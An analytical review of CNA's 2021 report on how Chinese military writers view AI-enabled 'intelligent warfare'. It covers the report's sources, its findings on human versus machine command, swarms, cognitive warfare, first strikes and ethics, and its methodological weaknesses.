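# The CNA report "The PLA and Intelligent Warfare: A Preliminary Analysis" (2021)

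## What the report is and how it was made

*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, by Kevin Pollpeter and Amanda Kerrigan, is a 46-page study of how Chinese writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change war. The American research organization CNA published it on 1 October 2021 with the subtitle "A Preliminary Analysis". "PLA" stands for the People's Liberation Army, the armed forces of China's Communist Party. Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed 52 articles, most of them from the PLA's official newspaper, to learn how the writers describe what the Chinese military calls intelligent warfare, how they picture its battlefields, and how they think humans and machines will interact. They also asked what this means for the US military. They call the writers "PRC writers", after the People's Republic of China, which distinguishes them from the PLA and the government, since neither is bound by the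 views in a signed newspaper article.

### CNA and the authors

CNA is a nonprofit based in Arlington, Virginia. One of its two arms, the Center for Naval Analyses, is a federally funded research and development center that serves the Department of the Navy. CNA describes such a center as an organization with a long-term contract to serve one government sponsor. These centers may not compete for other federal requests for proposals or do most kinds of commercial work. The Center for Naval Analyses traces its history to 1942, when a group of civilian scientists began helping the Navy fight German submarines.

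The study came from CNA's China and Indo-Pacific Security Affairs Division. According to CNA's page *China and Indo-Pacific Security Affairs*, the division has 40 analysts, all with Asian-language skills, who work for the Defense Department and other sponsors. The study names no sponsor.

Both authors were research scientists at CNA when they appeared on a US Army podcast in December 2021, according to the guest biographies for The Convergence's *How China Fights* (2021). Pollpeter, a Chinese linguist, was best known for work on China's space program and had also written on Chinese views of information warfare. Kerrigan had a doctorate in China studies from Johns Hopkins University and had worked on Chinese developments in AI and on Chinese media responses to US military operations. Kerrigan has since moved to RAND, another American research organization, to study China's approach to artificial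 general intelligence.

The title page also credits "contributions by Andrew Ilachinski", without specifying them. CNA's staff page *Andrew Ilachinski, Ph.D.* lists a doctorate in theoretical physics, two of the earliest agent-based models of land warfare (simulations in which many separate units each follow their own rules) and a 2017 review of AI, autonomy and swarms in military use. The study therefore had a technical specialist available, but its two lead authors work from Chinese sources, and it analyzes texts.

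### Three stages and a loop

Chinese military thought divides modernization into three stages. The first, mechanization, covers much of the twentieth century. Machines replaced human strength, and what mattered was how far platforms such as ships, tanks and aircraft could travel and how much their ammunition could destroy. The second, informatization, began in the 1990s and emphasizes the networks that link platforms. A force wins at this stage by collecting information and denying it to the enemy. In the third, intelligentization, AI and autonomous systems become decisive. Autonomous systems are machines that can carry out some or all of a task without a human directing each step. Unlike information systems, which assist people, AI takes over functions that people used to perform.

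Pollpeter and Kerrigan draw this three-stage scheme largely from a single November 2019 article in *China National Defense News*. The PLA's actual progress is less orderly, since it is working on the third stage before finishing the second. In November 2020, China's Ministry of National Defense described mechanization as "basically achieved" but claimed only significant progress in informatization. Two years later, Xi Jinping, China's leader, called for developing all three together, according to the show notes of The Convergence's *The AI Study Buddy at the Army War College Part 2*.

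Chinese writers often use an American model, the OODA loop, to explain what AI adds. John Boyd, a US Air Force officer, described decision-making in combat as a cycle of four steps: observe, orient (make sense of the information), decide, and act. The action changes the situation, so the cycle begins again. A side that completes it faster leaves its opponent reacting to conditions that no longer hold. In the articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed, informatization speeds up the transmission of information, while intelligent warfare speeds up the entire loop. The writers also use the model's terms to argue about human control, since a human can take part in some steps and not others.

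Pollpeter and Kerrigan found their articles by searching for two terms. *Intelligent warfare* (zhinenghua zhanzheng) tends to mean the use of AI in fighting, including types of combat operation and the future battlefield. *Military intelligentization* (junshi zhinenghua) is broader and covers AI for every military purpose, in peace and war. Writers often put the two together, and sometimes they give the narrower term the broader meaning. Searching for both brought in subjects not closely related to combat, such as military management data, the topic of a September 2019 article in *PLA Daily*.

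### The 52 articles

The sample runs from 18 October 2017 to 1 December 2020. It starts on the day Xi, in his report to the 19th Party Congress, called on the PLA to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". Party congresses meet every five years and set the direction of policy, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan wanted to see what the discussion looked like after that speech. They searched for the two terms, kept 52 articles from six newspapers, and coded them, tagging each with the themes it touches.

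The study gives each newspaper's share as a percentage. Only one set of whole numbers fits those percentages and adds up to 52:

| Newspaper | Share printed in the study | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily* | 69% | 36 |
| *Study Times* | 9% | 5 |
| *China Social Science News* | 8% | 4 |
| *China National Defense News* | 6% | 3 |
| *Science & Technology Daily* | 4% | 2 |
| *China Youth Daily* | 4% | 2 |

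(Five of 52 is 9.6 percent, which would normally round to 10. The printed 9 keeps the column's total at 100.)

*PLA Daily* is the military's official newspaper, and the Political Work Department of the Central Military Commission publishes *China National Defense News*. Of the 52 articles, 39 (75 percent) come from these two newspapers. Over a quarter of the articles, so at least 14, had authors affiliated with the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's highest-level institute for military science. That affiliation gives the sample some standing, because these authors' job is to think about future war for the PLA.

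The articles the report analyzes are newspaper commentary, not doctrine, which would tell PLA units how to fight, or military journal research, which would have room for a technical argument. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that the ideas in the articles may not represent official policy, and claim only that they may reveal issues under consideration in the wider Chinese military community. They add that opinions in such outlets do not always match technological reality and that technical questions get little attention, so the study may not reflect the AI that the PLA is actually developing or deploying. The report does not show what the PLA has bought or fielded.

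Those warnings are on page 3. The abstract is less careful. Its second sentence describes the PLA itself as "conceptualizing" a battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy, and only the third mentions articles by writers. Inferring the PLA's views from those of the writers may well be justified, but 52 commentaries cannot establish that the institution shares them.

Because of its starting date, the sample also has no articles from before Xi's speech, so readers cannot use it to judge how much the speech changed. Every author wrote after Xi had publicly endorsed intelligentization, and it would be surprising if any of them openly doubted in the military's own newspaper that the PLA should pursue AI at all, whatever officers think in private. More limited criticism did appear, including a *PLA Daily* article titled "Military Intelligentization Also Has 'Shortcomings'".

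### What a reader can check

Pollpeter and Kerrigan give frequencies for four themes:

- human-machine teaming, the division of military tasks between people and AI systems that work together: 34 of 52 articles (65 percent)
- at least one of data, algorithms and computing power: 31 articles (60 percent)
- ethical issues: 11 articles (21 percent)
- the future battlefield: "about one-fifth", so 10 or 11 articles

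The report gives only four figures and otherwise describes quantities with words such as "most", "many", "several", "some" and "a minority". The figures count articles by topic, so they don't measure how common each opinion is. For example, 34 articles discuss human-machine teaming, but the report doesn't count how many of their writers want a human in charge. Its best-known finding is that most writers expect humans to remain in command while a minority expect machines to replace them, and it gives no number for either group.

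Readers cannot reproduce the report's counts. The report includes no coding scheme, so they cannot tell what an article had to contain to count as discussing, say, ethics. It also leaves out whether one person or two did the coding, how often they agreed, and which database or search engine was used. Nor is it clear whether the 52 articles were every match or a selection of the relevant ones. Thirty-six articles from *PLA Daily* over some 37 months is about one a month, which seems low for a daily newspaper covering a priority set by the country's leader. Later surveys used other samples, so they offer some check on the findings but cannot confirm the counts.

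The study also has no full list of the articles. Its references name 39 Chinese articles from inside the window, which leaves at least 13 of the 52 unidentified. The table suggests that most of these are from *PLA Daily*. Three of the 39 don't fit the table: two are credited to *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, and one to *People's Daily*, and neither publication is among the six newspapers. These three may be reprints, since *Qiushi*'s website also hosts an article that the study credits to *PLA Daily*, where it first appeared.

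The 39 articles in the sample are not all independent of one another. Of those that can be identified, Chen Dongheng wrote or co-wrote four, and three others belong to a weekly *PLA Daily* series on military big data that authors at the Academy of Military Sciences produced from September to November 2019. Each instalment would presumably count toward the 31 articles on data, algorithms or computing power, though the number of instalments in the sample is unknown. The series therefore probably accounts for some of the interest in data that the study reports. The figure is still evidence of interest, since the Academy chose to run the series and the newspaper chose to print it, but it does not mean that 31 people each came to the same view.

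Some of the evidence also comes from outside the sample. In a few cases this is obvious and harmless. For example, the report presents China's 2018 position paper to the United Nations on autonomous weapons as the government's official stance. But it uses three other outside sources to support claims about what the surveyed writers think. One is a *PLA Daily* article from 17 October 2017, the day before the sample period begins, and it is missing from the reference list. The other two come from the journal *China Military Science*, one from 2014 and one from 2017.

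All three appear in the passage on cognitive warfare, meaning operations to change what an enemy perceives, believes or decides. Pollpeter and Kerrigan report a prediction there that operations to falsify, block or manipulate an enemy's data will become more common in intelligent warfare, and the footnote cites only the two journal articles. Both articles are about conflict in cyberspace, and the older one appeared three years before the speech that defines the sample. They may contain something close to the prediction, but they are not evidence of what writers were arguing after October 2017. Readers have more reason to check the footnotes on this theme than on any other in the study.

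The remaining faults are small. The study dates the "Shortcomings" article 27 December 2020, after the window closes, but the article's link carries the date 27 February 2020, so the later date is almost certainly a mistake. A footnote in the chapter on command cites an unrelated work. None of the study's faults suggests that Pollpeter and Kerrigan misread their sources, but because of them the study is more useful as a guide to the range of arguments in the Chinese military press than as a measurement of how common each argument is, and "preliminary" is a fair word for it.

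CNA kept following this kind of writing after the study's sample closed. In November 2021 it launched a biweekly newsletter, *The China AI and Autonomy Report*, whose first issue promoted the study. The 16 December issue summarized a *PLA Daily* article that predicted AI would cut the OODA loop to seconds. It also covered a *PLA Daily* article in which a researcher at the PLA's National Defense University called for more work on the "winning mechanism" of intelligent warfare, meaning what would decide such a war, but did not identify it. The newspaper had already run an article on the subject in January 2019, titled "Where is the Winning Mechanism of Intelligent Warfare?"

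## What the writers say about AI and who commands

Li Minghai, who wrote that article, is a senior colonel at the National Defense University. Wang and Dotson (2019), in *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control*, credit Li with a new set of terms for how the PLA might use emerging technology. Li is one of the few writers to define intelligent warfare. Most of the articles in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample never do, and the one definition the study quotes comes from an article about intelligentization, the broader term.

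*PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022), a survey of much the same press by Iida Masafumi of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, cites two definitions of intelligent warfare. In *PLA Daily* in July 2018, Li Shijiang and two co-authors called it a form of war that relies mainly on AI technologies and methods. Li Minghai defined it as integrated war that runs on the Internet of Things (networks of connected devices), uses intelligent weapons and matching methods, and takes place on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in cyberspace, across the electromagnetic spectrum and in people's minds. Neither definition indicates how much AI a war must involve to count as intelligent.

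Pollpeter and Kerrigan draw on the articles to describe intelligent warfare as warfare that is based on AI and autonomous systems, joins human and machine intelligence, and uses AI in every military function, support as well as combat. This description is loose enough to cover two different expectations. Some writers think AI will produce a new kind of war, as gunpowder and the steam engine did. Others, such as Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College, call intelligent warfare the highest form of informatized warfare. Two civilian scholars, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, are more cautious still. In *The Impact of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance* (2020), they treat current AI as a tool that processes data by explicit rules, and expect it to lead to informatized warfare fought by intelligent units.

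Iida suggests that the disagreement comes from different forecasts of the technology. Writers who expect AI to replace human judgment fairly soon will see a break with the past, while those who expect it only to assist people will see continuity. If so, the debates over the nature of intelligent warfare and over who will command in it are largely the same.

### Data, algorithms and computing power

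The writers name data, algorithms and computing power as three foundations for military AI. A system learns from data and, in battle, also uses it to track what is happening. Algorithms turn the data into something a commander can use, such as an identified target, a prediction or a recommended course of action. Computing power determines how much data the algorithms can handle and how quickly.

An article in *PLA Daily* (2021), published a few months after the sample closes, compares data systems to a body. Sensors are the points of touch, surveillance systems give perception in depth, and information networks are the nerves that connect scattered reports so they can confirm one another. Such a system is vulnerable because it depends on the data it takes in. An article in *PLA Daily* (2020) warned that algorithms built on big data remain fragile when someone has poisoned the data, and that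 in war each side will try to break into the other's systems.

Some writers conclude that war will become a contest of algorithms, which Li Minghai calls the "algorithm game". Li Fenglei and colleagues at the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, expect the side with the better algorithms to win, because these determine what its AI can do. The reasoning is that once machines do most of the sensing and deciding, the quality of a force's decisions depends on its software. Chang Chih-wei's *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, a Taiwanese naval journal article, later uses the same phrase for the way the PLA now runs its war games.

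But the three foundations depend on each other, and algorithms may not be the scarce one. Researchers publish many algorithms, while combat data is hard to get, particularly for a military that has not fought a major war since 1979.

### The case for lasting human primacy

According to Pollpeter and Kerrigan, most of the writers expect humans to stay in command, for four main reasons:

- Machines need people to design and manage them.
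- War is a conflict between people, whatever they fight with.
- Machines lack creativity.
- Humans are better than machines at finding the weak points of machines.

These arguments have Marxist and Maoist roots. Marx regarded a machine as past human labor in solid form, so he saw its power as that of the people who made it. Mao argued in 1938, in the lectures published as *On Protracted War*, that weapons matter in war but people decide the outcome. China was then fighting a better-equipped Japanese army, and the doctrine gave the Chinese a reason to expect victory. Mao also held that people differ from things in their capacity for conscious, purposeful action, and Chinese Marxists have used versions of that idea ever since.

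Iida summarizes an April 2019 *PLA Daily* article by Wang Ronghui, of the Army Academy of Armored Forces, that contains both strands. Wang calls big data, deep learning and smart chips products of human wisdom. In Wang's view, people remain the subject of war because only they can take the initiative, and machines cannot surpass their creativity, thinking or ability to adapt. Wang therefore places humans at the core of the OODA loop, as those who decide on, design and command wars.

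The four arguments do not all support the same conclusion. People do design and manage machines, but that would remain true even if the machines then fought an entire battle unsupervised. The argument that war is a conflict between people is relevant to who decides to fight, and for what, but it gives little reason to have a person approve each shot. Only the arguments about creativity and weak points concern whether humans would command better, and better machines could overturn them because they depend on what machines can do at a given time.

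The claim that people decide wars is party orthodoxy, so a writer can repeat it in *PLA Daily* without having thought hard about AI, while a writer who says that machines will take over has to depart from the party's position. How often the orthodox view appears in a military newspaper is therefore weak evidence of how many officers hold it.

### Speed, complexity and AlphaGo

On the other side of the debate, Dong Jianmin argued in *China National Defense News* in February 2019 that people cannot take in the volume of information a future battlefield will produce, or keep up as it changes, so decisions left to the commander alone would come too late. Pollpeter and Kerrigan report that a minority of writers go further and expect machines to make the decisions, with humans supporting them.

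According to the 2021 *PLA Daily* article, one pass through the OODA loop took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones that could both find and strike a target did so almost at once. The article calls decisions based only on a commander's experience dull and slow by comparison.

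The figures seem to measure the time from finding a target to hitting it. The fall in that time is a good reason to automate air defense, but it has much less bearing on whether to open a second front, which a general can still take a day to decide.

The value of speed also depends on how fast the opponent is. The 2020 *PLA Daily* article describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each great power adopts AI it knows is unreliable because it fears falling behind. A military could therefore let AI make decisions that its officers would rather make themselves.

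Writers who expect machines to surpass commanders also point to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one in March 2016. A paper from the Hoover Institution lists the match among the events that prompted the Chinese government's strong support for AI, because it seemed to show that Western AI was ahead. The military writers concluded that a machine that had beaten a master at a game of strategy might one day beat a general.

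The AlphaGo match does not show that a machine could command an army. Both Go players see the whole board, the rules never change, and AlphaGo could practice against itself as often as its makers liked. A commander sees only part of the battlefield, faces an enemy who is trying to deceive, and cannot rehearse the actual war. The match is stronger evidence against the claim that machines lack creativity, one of the four arguments for human primacy, because professional players found some of AlphaGo's moves original.

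### How much humans would keep

The writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample propose several divisions of labor that fall between full human control and full machine control. With the most human control, humans make the decisions at every level, from a single engagement to the whole war, and AI helps them. With less, humans assign targets and missions, and machines scout, strike and assess the damage. With the least, humans only set goals and supply the software and data.

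These arrangements differ in how often a person enters the OODA loop. Under the tightest human control, a person decides on every pass. When humans assign missions, they decide once, and the machines may then go through the loop many times. When humans only set goals, they do most of their part before the fighting starts.

Yuan Yun and two co-authors, from the Academy of Military Sciences, made a more detailed proposal in *PLA Daily* in April 2019, which Iida describes. It varies the arrangement with the level of command:

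| Level | Who decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Mainly AI | Air defense, missile defense, network defense |
| Campaign | Humans, with part of the authority passing to AI | Planning operations, assigning tasks, allocating resources |
| Strategic | Humans, with AI as an aid | Senior personnel, starting and ending a war, weapons of mass destruction |

Humans would take direct command even of a tactical action if it were politically sensitive, had a special purpose or took place in a complex environment. At the strategic level, Yuan and colleagues want people to keep the final decision however good AI becomes. The scheme relies on machines at the tactical level, where the argument about speed is strongest, and on people at the strategic level, where the argument about human purposes is strongest. The exceptions are difficult to apply because somebody has to notice that a tactical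 action is politically sensitive before the machine has finished it, and Yuan and colleagues want machines to handle tactical actions because people react too slowly.

Li Minghai's January 2019 article instead divides decisions into three kinds. In human-machine decisions, people handle what calls for art and machines do the calculation. In "cloud brain" decisions, a network links dispersed units, serves as their command and control center, and reconfigures itself after a cyberattack. In the third kind, which Li expects eventually, neural networks make strategic decisions with no human involvement. Yuan and colleagues rule out this third kind three months later in the newspaper that published Li's article. The article reads more like a forecast than a plan, though The Washington Times (2019) reported it as an outline of how the PLA plans to deploy AI.

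### "Most" and "a minority"

Pollpeter and Kerrigan don't give the size of either group, but their footnotes offer a rough idea. They cite about 17 of the 52 articles, or a third, when discussing human primacy, and six in the passage on machine takeover. Five of these six, including the ones by He Lei, Li Minghai and Chai Shan, are also among the sources for human primacy.

If the footnotes are a fair guide, about 18 articles address the question. Roughly 12 support only human primacy, five support both sides and one supports only machine takeover. "Most" may be right for the writers who address the issue, but the footnotes don't establish it for the whole sample or show two camps.

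A writer can consistently give command to humans in some cases and to machines in others. For Li Minghai it depends on the date, with people and machines sharing decisions first and machines deciding alone later. It can also depend on the level of command. Chai Shan's July 2019 article in *PLA Daily* describes drone swarms that organize and coordinate themselves under the control of an algorithm, and someone who accepts that for a swarm can still want a human to run the campaign. Xu Chunlei and Yang Wenzhe helped write two articles that *PLA Daily* ran a week apart in January 2020. The first, on what intelligent warfare will leave unchanged, stressed the importance of humans. The second, on what it will change, predicted a "command brain" that merges the commander's mind with the machine.

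A proper count would also have to separate writers who predict machine control from those who want it. The 2020 *PLA Daily* article, which falls within the sample period but is not in the study's bibliography, warns that human supervision may weaken greatly or disappear, from tactics up to strategic decisions.

Iida's survey supports a milder version of the claim. It finds that the prevailing view is that humans and AI will make decisions together, and that the belief that humans should have the final say at high levels is firmly entrenched. But Iida finds no consensus on how to divide the roles, and notes that the writers had not even settled on a term for joint decision-making. Iida gives no counts either, and because the two studies draw on some of the same articles, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent samples would be. In the Japanese original of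 2020, Iida also cites the scholar Asano Ryo, who observes that the PLA's theorists are keen on intelligent warfare but its practitioners are reluctant. Theorists write most newspaper essays on future war, so the essays may reflect little of what the officers who would have to hand over authority think.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan's chapter on command also relies heavily on one writer, citing an article by Li Xu in nine of its 31 footnotes. The bibliography lists the writer as "Xu, Li", which is probably correct, with Xu as the family name. Iida cites what is evidently the same article, on why people will not be able to walk away from intelligent warfare, and places it in *People's Daily*. The chapter's most-used source may therefore come from outside the six sampled newspapers.

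Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite the wrong source for an important claim. They report the view that humans should keep control throughout the OODA loop, but their only source is an essay on Chinese migrants by Wang Gungwu, a historian of the overseas Chinese. They cite the same essay in a second footnote. They probably meant Wang Ronghui's *PLA Daily* article "Perspective on the Future of Intelligentized Warfare" (30 April 2019), which makes almost exactly this argument and falls within the sample period. If so, the view they report is genuine.

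## What the writers expect in battle, and what the report infers

The writers disagree about who will command, but those who describe the battlefield all expect AI to take people off it. In *PLA Daily* in October 2018, Lu Zhisheng imagined machines that find targets by themselves and launch attacks according to each target's location, size and condition. Pollpeter and Kerrigan list four types of unmanned operation:

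- **Lone wolf:** a single machine operates independently. The writers hardly develop this idea.
- **Trojan horse:** machines move secretly to a position chosen in advance, to achieve surprise.
- **Swarm:** a large number of cheap machines act together.
- **Mothership swarm:** a larger craft carries and commands smaller ones, some with crews and some without, in an attack meant to overwhelm the defenses.

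Swarms get the most attention, largely because they are cheap. In *Study Times* in August 2018, Tao Liang predicted that thousands of low-cost machines would attack at once and exhaust expensive defenses. A defender could shoot most of them down and still run out of missiles. Swarms could also scout at close range, jam and deceive, and they would be hard to destroy. If both sides had them, Tao expected wars of attrition between swarms, which would presumably favor the side that can build machines faster.

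Li Minghai expects better weapons to let fewer and smaller units do what once took large forces. Pollpeter and Kerrigan treat this as the opposite of the swarm argument, but the two are compatible if a small unit can control a large swarm. They don't resolve this in their own summary of the battlefield, where they open the chapter by reporting that missions will need fewer platforms and describe swarms of thousands on the next page.

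Unmanned weapons can also go where people can't easily operate. Chong Zhiqiang suggested in December 2019 that an autonomous weapon could move secretly through deep space or the deep sea to get close to an important target or chokepoint. The study's summary also lists the polar regions, which do not appear in its chapter on the battlefield. Yin Junsong and Cheng Gang see a growing role for AI in space, cyber, biological and cognitive warfare.

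### Cognitive warfare

Some writers consider cognitive warfare the most important part of intelligent warfare. Li Dapeng argues in *China Youth Daily* that war remains a political contest between people even when machines do the fighting, so the most effective way to win is to change what those people think. The hope is to weaken the enemy's morale and win without fighting, an ideal that goes back to the ancient strategist Sun Tzu.

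Chong's list of methods includes fake sounds and images online, immersive virtual reality, tampering with the software of command systems, and seizing control of enemy machines by cyber or electromagnetic means. The term covers attacks on machines as well as on minds because both can disrupt the OODA loop. A commander who receives false data may misread the situation and decide badly, even if nobody has tried to persuade them of anything. An AI system working from the same data could make the same mistake faster. The more a military relies on AI, the more its enemy gains by corrupting its data and algorithms or cutting off its computing power.

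Dong Jianmin cites a drone attack on a Russian air base in Syria, in which Russian troops used electronic warfare to take control of six of the 13 drones. Dong calls the episode a prototype of "attacking the mind and controlling the brain", but the drones had no crews, and taking them over did not change anyone's mind. Pollpeter and Kerrigan date the attack to December 2017. That is probably wrong, because the numbers match the attack that Russia's Defense Ministry reported for the night of 5–6 January 2018, on the Khmeimim air base and the naval facility at Tartus.

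Other claims are much less credible. Dong and Wang Ronghui discuss using electroencephalograms to "inject" thoughts into a person's brain, but an electroencephalogram only records the brain's electrical activity. Lu Shaode, citing unnamed media reports, claims that the US military used a brain-control weapon in 2007 to make many Iraqi insurgents surrender, and that Russia has a "zombie gun" that controls thoughts and behavior. Lu offers no evidence for either claim, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan report both without assessing them.

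A reader has to judge these articles claim by claim, because the same writers also made reasonable arguments. Dong argued that commanders can't absorb all the information a future battlefield will produce, and Wang argued for keeping humans at the core of the OODA loop.

### Faster decisions, first strikes and more wars

Some writers, including Li Minghai, expect AI to cut decision times from seconds to milliseconds or even nanoseconds. The gain would come from earlier warning, self-organizing sensor networks, and algorithms that quickly turn data into usable intelligence. The nanosecond figure can't be literal, since light travels only about 30 centimeters in that time.

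Some writers expect intelligent warfare to favor the side that attacks first. Chong calls the ability to strike first an "eternal winning mechanism" and expects intelligent warfare to strengthen it. Wang Ronghui points out that autonomous weapons are stealthy and can wait in ambush, so a military could spread them over a wide area in advance and use them for a surprise attack. Li Minghai expects operations to become more daring and less predictable with unmanned systems that can switch roles.

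Cheap robots may also make war more likely. Zhao Yun and Zhang Huang, in an ethical review of intelligent warfare in *China Social Science News*, and Chen Dongheng, in *Study Times*, argue that robots reduce casualties and the financial cost of war. A government that expects few casualties has less reason to avoid war. Some writers add that such weapons would help weak countries fight strong ones on more equal terms and give terrorists new ways to attack.

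Two articles offer a more hopeful view. They compare the destructive power of AI weapons to that of nuclear weapons, and argue that in a closely connected world the effects of a war fought with them would be so severe that states would act to limit those effects. One of the two is Zhao and Zhang's, which Pollpeter and Kerrigan also cite for the opposite prediction, so here too the writers can't be sorted into opposing camps. The nuclear comparison is weakest for cheap drones, the weapons that cause the most worry here. A single nuclear strike can be catastrophic, but drones do their damage gradually, so a government may never reach a point at which restraint seems urgent.

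### Three weaknesses

The writers do not treat AI as invincible. They describe three weaknesses:

- **Physical dependence.** AI needs electricity, networks and command centers. An enemy can attack these with explosives, electronic warfare, electromagnetic pulse weapons or cyberattacks.
- **Bad data.** Corrupted data can mislead an AI system, and errors in recognizing images or voices can make it fall for disguises. Luo Fengqi, in *PLA Daily*, blames the shortcomings of deep learning, whose results are hard to interpret and to trust.
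- **Inflexibility.** A system that has mastered Go still works only within a specific range of problems, so it may respond badly to a new weapon or tactic.

Cognitive warfare is supposed to exploit the first two weaknesses in an enemy, but they would apply equally to the PLA. The third conflicts with Li Minghai's expectation that AI command systems will respond flexibly to a changing battle. It also depends most on the state of the technology, and AI has become far more general since the articles behind it appeared in 2019 and 2020. Jingdong Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* describes Chinese work that treats generative AI as a support for decisions on a constantly changing battlefield. Such systems could still be unreliable against an enemy who is trying to fool them.

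### Three ethical problems

The first ethical problem is indiscriminate killing. An autonomous weapon may fail to tell civilians from soldiers, and it has no compassion or guilt to restrain it. Chen Dongheng and Li Xinan support this concern by claiming that civilians account for a third of the deaths from recent US drone strikes abroad. Even if the figure is right, it is poor evidence about autonomous weapons, because human crews operated those drones.

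It is more relevant to the second problem, numbness toward killing. Zhao and Zhang cite research in which people became bolder and more violent in a virtual world, where they don't feel the fear or pain of death. They worry that operators will treat unmanned war like a video game.

The third problem is who should answer for what a weapon does. Candidates include the programmer, the arms dealer, the buyer, the maintainer, the field commander and even the weapon itself. Wu Jiaxi and Qiao Pu warn that when responsibility is spread so widely, nobody may feel much guilt. Chen Cong, in a January 2018 article on the law, proposed assigning liability by the degree of human involvement:

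| Human involvement | Who is liable |
|---|---|
| Possibly none in the decision, as in air defense that has to react at once | The developer of the system |
| People decide as part of a human-machine team | Those people, for the results of human error |
| AI only supplies data, simulations and predictions | The commander |

The liability scheme would give commanders who want to avoid blame a reason to choose the most autonomous weapon available. A commander is fully liable when AI only gives advice, but the developer is liable when the machine acts alone, even though the commander decides to use it. The middle category, in which humans and machines work as a team, also leaves a gap because it covers human error but not the machine's mistakes.

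### From the writers' opinions to the PLA's intentions

In their conclusions, Pollpeter and Kerrigan infer from the writers' expectations that the PLA may seek to strike first with autonomous systems. This is the most serious of their inferences about what the PLA may do.

The section on first strikes cites four of the 52 articles. By the study's own account, Wang Ronghui writes about surprise and Li Minghai about flexibility, which are both useful at any stage of a war. Zhao and Zhang were reviewing the ethics of intelligent warfare, so they may well have meant their point about first strikes as a warning. Only Chong clearly presents striking first as a way to win, and one article is very weak evidence of what the PLA intends.

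The study's summary and conclusions extend the writers' claim to preemption, which means attacking an enemy who seems about to attack, but the chapter on the writers' views doesn't mention preemption. The summary, but not the conclusions, limits the inference to gaining an advantage over the United States "during an armed conflict", which is much less alarming than starting a war.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan have a better argument, which doesn't come from the articles. They cite the Pentagon's 2020 report on China's military for the view that the PLA's strategy of "active defense" has a strong offensive component, including first strikes and possibly preemption. If so, weapons that make a first strike easier would suit the PLA's existing strategy. The articles add a little support by showing that at least some Chinese writers have noticed this.

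The report found no discussion in the articles of how a first strike might escalate a conflict. The sample can't show whether anyone else in China was thinking about the problem, though it would be worrying if nobody was. Yuan cites a 2019 article by Luo Yi in the magazine *World Affairs* on how AI might raise the risk of nuclear war, and a 2020 article by Wu Xiaolong and two co-authors on AI's effect on nuclear weapons. Both appeared during the study's period, but not in its six newspapers. According to Yuan, Chinese analysts worry that AI could help an attacker find nuclear weapons, which would weaken a country's ability to retaliate, and that it could leave leaders less time to decide. *PLA Daily* itself published an article on AI and global strategic stability in July 2021, about seven months after the sample closed. None of this is quite about what happens after a conventional first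 strike by drones. Still, the lack of discussion probably reflects the kind of article in the sample more than Chinese thinking as a whole. Later studies return to this question.

### Which weak army, and which strong one?

Pollpeter and Kerrigan also suggest that the writers may be thinking of the United States when they say AI will help weak militaries beat strong ones. Several articles support this reading, since they say AI could let the PLA catch up with or overtake the US military.

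But China is the stronger power in most conflicts it might fight with its neighbors. Pollpeter and Kerrigan acknowledge in their conclusions, but not in their summary, that the writers may be recognizing that autonomous weapons could help weaker militaries defend themselves against China. The context favors this more cautious reading, since the passage about evening the odds appears among the reasons why war may become more likely, next to the point about terrorists. Li Xu also credits the PLA's past victories over stronger enemies to human strategy, which Li says intelligent machines cannot imitate.

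The study also found no proposals to use AI to make up for the "five incapables". This is the PLA's own phrase for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. The absence is surprising at first, because AI that helps commanders assess a situation and choose a plan would address at least two of these faults. The writers may have preferred to describe the problem as a limit of the human brain, as Dong does, rather than a failing of Chinese officers. Articles about poor officers may also not have contained the study's search terms. Either way, the finding concerns how the writers justify AI, and it doesn't rule out PLA interest in using AI for this purpose.

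Pollpeter and Kerrigan also expect the PLA to put more effort into propaganda, disinformation and attacks on enemy data, perhaps with a larger role for the Strategic Support Force, which the PLA has since disbanded. The prediction about attacking data, at least, plausibly follows from what the writers they cite say about AI's weaknesses. They also suggest that widespread autonomy could reduce the value of political indoctrination and the will to fight, which the PLA has long regarded as its advantages. This is a reasonable inference, but it is their own. Ma Rongsheng, one of the writers they cite, argues that firm political beliefs and heroism will still let a weaker force defeat a stronger one.

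### Openness to rules, and China's position at the United Nations

Some writers want international rules for military AI, but they seldom say what the rules should be. Yuan Yi made the boldest proposal, arguing in *PLA Daily* in October 2019 that a major power should be the first to promise not to develop highly automated weapons or use them offensively. Pollpeter and Kerrigan infer from such articles that China is open to discussing norms. They also cite a joint article by Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, then president of the Brookings Institution. In it, Fu called for official US-Chinese negotiations.

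The Chinese government took a much narrower position in a 2018 paper for the UN. It supported a ban only on fully autonomous lethal weapons, meaning those with no human control, and opposed restrictions on developing AI technology. Pollpeter and Kerrigan conclude that such a ban would permit the vast majority of autonomous weapons. It would also permit much of what Yuan Yi wanted a major power to renounce. The study offers few other chances to compare a writer in the military's newspaper with official policy.

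China has since said more in favor of rules. Its arms control ambassador, Li Song, told a UN review conference that great powers in particular should show restraint in developing AI weapons, as the South China Morning Post reported. But China has kept its definition of a banned weapon narrow. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a Chinese working paper of 2022 set five conditions that a weapon must meet together:

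- It is lethal.
- It is fully autonomous, so that nobody can intervene.
- Nobody can terminate its operation.
- Its effects are indiscriminate.
- It evolves beyond human control.

A weapon with a working off switch would not meet the third condition, so it would not be banned, however autonomous it was. It would need only "appropriate" human involvement. China had not changed this test by the end of the 2025 talks. Few militaries would want a weapon that met all five conditions, so China would lose very little under the ban.

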